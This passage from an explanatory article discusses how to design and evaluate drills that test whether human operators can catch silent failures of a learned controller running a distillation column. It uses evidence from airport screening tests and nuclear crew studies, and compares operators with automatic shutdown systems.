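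Realistic tests are hard to produce. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the airport's test images, and the ratings imply that about a third of such images contain a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for images of bags and 65% for loose items in trays. If screeners recognised every flawed image as a test and caught it, an overall detection rate of 88% would mean they caught only about 82% of the convincing ones. This assumption is extreme, because the raters knew that every image contained a threat and could have the software outline it.

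Tests can also change the ability they measure. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, asked 102 students to look for a letter T that appeared in one display in ten. The students found more of the rare targets when the researchers added displays that contained a T and told them afterwards where it was. When there were two possible targets, detection improved mainly for the one that appeared more often in the added displays.

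Testing operators with planted faults could make them better at catching real ones. But the improvement may vanish if the tests stop, and it may not extend to other kinds of fault. An operator who has practised spotting stuck level sensors could still miss an error in how a controller interprets weather data.

### What a drill can repair

The formula λT/2 assumes that a fault appears at a random moment and stays until a test reveals it. Some human failures fit this description. An operator may have forgotten the response, or someone may have locked the valve that the operator needs to close. A drill exposes these problems, supervisors fix them, and more frequent drills leave less time for them to do harm.

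Other failures end before anyone can find them. An operator who is exhausted at four in the morning, or busy with another alarm, may perform perfectly in a drill the next day. Running ten times as many drills can only give a better estimate of how common such lapses are, rather than make them ten times rarer, and the estimate will improve only if some drills take place at four in the morning.

Practice can also hide how an operator would normally perform. Technicians who test a valve record the condition in which they found it before they adjust anything. The equivalent for an operator is the first attempt after months of ordinary work. If a supervisor coaches the operator and records only the successful second attempt, the test measures how well a freshly trained person performs.

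### A drill programme for a distillation column

Suppose a plant has a column like the one at Yokkaichi, with a learned controller on two valves and 16 operators who take turns supervising it. An operator who switches off the controller has to set both valves by hand, so the drill should continue after the switch-off. The operator passes only by bringing the liquid level back within its limits before the deadline and holding it there for, say, half an hour.

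The drills would take place in a simulator with a copy of the control room's screens. Planting false readings on the real screens would be dangerous, because an operator might respond by moving a real valve, or dismiss a real fault as a test. A false gun in an X-ray image carries less risk because it does not change the bag. Engineers would have to check the simulator against the column, and they should not rely only on the model used to train the controller, since drills based on it would repeat its errors.

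The programme needs cases in which the operator should act and cases in which the operator should not:

- **Plain alarm.** The controller opens a valve too far and the level crosses its alarm limit.
- **Stuck sensor.** The controller's level reading stays normal while a separate gauge shows the level falling.
- **Hidden drift.** The level stays on target, but the controller needs a little more steam every hour because the heating equipment is getting dirty.
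- **Wrong cause.** The supply of waste heat fails, and the controller responds as it would to rain.
- **Strange but sound control.** The valves move in an unfamiliar way and the column is fine.
- **False alarm.** One sensor fails and sets off an alarm, while every other reading is normal.

The stuck sensor, the hidden drift and the wrong cause are silent failures, at least at first. In the last two cases on the list, the operator should leave the controller running. These cases show how often operators override it without good reason.

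Operators would know about the programme but not whether or when a fault will occur. Each session should include ordinary side tasks and a long quiet period, because a fault five minutes after the start would mainly test people who are waiting for it. Some sessions should take place during night shifts.

If each of the 16 operators faces four silent failures a year in drills, the plant gets 64 results. It can claim with 95% confidence that operators fail less than 10% of the time if they fail no more than two of those drills. Operators with a true failure rate of 5%, half the claimed limit, would still fail three or more in 63% of years. To pass reliably, the plant would need more drills or operators who fail even less often. It should also look at each type of fault separately, because if all 16 operators miss the same one, the problem is with the display or the training.

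At two hours a session, drills on the silent failures would take each operator eight hours a year, and the other cases would add to that. Bridges and Clark mention a nuclear plant that set aside 60 hours a year for each operator to demonstrate responses to critical alarms, so this much time is not absurd. The drills may still cost more than the steam savings from one column justify. An independent level alarm would be cheaper than a year of drills on stuck sensors, and it would also help in real emergencies.

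After retraining the controller, engineers would have to repeat much of the programme before putting the new version into service. The response to a high-level alarm should stay the same, provided the new controller cannot make the level rise faster. But the new version may fail in new ways, and its normal valve movements may look different, so earlier results no longer show whether operators can tell good control from bad. The plant could include these drills in its annual programme if it introduced one new version a year, but with a new version every month it would need 64 silent-failure drills a month to maintain the same claim. If the controller learned continuously, the results would be out of date before the drills were finished.

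If too many drills fail, the plant can improve the display, add an alarm or retrain its operators, and repeat the drills. Until the operators pass, the plant should leave them out of its risk calculation and rely on the other safeguards.

### What operators do better than valves

A shutdown system acts on a false reading just as it does on a true one. An operator can recognise a false alarm by comparing the reading with others, calling a colleague or sending someone to look. Preventing a needless shutdown also avoids the start-up that would follow, and according to Bridges and Clark, about half of the chemical industry's major accidents happen during start-up. The same judgement can lead an operator to dismiss a real alarm, so drills should measure how often operators act on false alarms and how often they dismiss real ones.

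Operators can also succeed where their instructions fail. In the burst-tube test with missing readings, the usual signs of radiation were absent, so the procedures did not clearly direct crews to the right page. Seven of the 14 crews still met the deadline. According to Bye, most of these worked out the problem themselves, mainly from the rising level in one steam generator. An automatic system with a fixed radiation limit would have missed the problem because the usual signs of radiation were absent.

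However, half of the crews did not manage it, even though they were licensed professionals who worked in teams and trained regularly for emergencies. A lone operator beside a learned controller would probably do worse. The result is a good reason to keep people in the control room, but it does not justify removing a shutdown system because they are there.

| | Shutdown system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
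| Trigger | A measurement crosses a fixed limit | An alarm, or something the operator notices |
| Speed | Often seconds, though a large valve may take minutes | Averages of 2 to 7 minutes in the 98 drills, after receiving the card |
| What tests cover | Sensor, logic and valve, if the test is complete | Often only the response; noticing requires a simulator or planted faults |
| Known failure modes | Stuck sensor, jammed or leaking valve, forgotten bypass, wrong limit | Missed signal, wrong diagnosis, late action, fatigue, surprise, needless override |
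| Evidence for the failure figure | Records from many similar devices, plus regular proof tests | Drills at the plant: 29 without a failure for 10%, 299 for 1% |
| Effect of a controller update | Equipment unchanged, but engineers must recheck its limits, speed and workload | Old results on silent failures no longer apply |
| Ability to handle the unforeseen | Acts whatever the cause, but only if its own measurement crosses the limit | Sometimes finds a solution nobody planned, at a rate nobody can state in advance |
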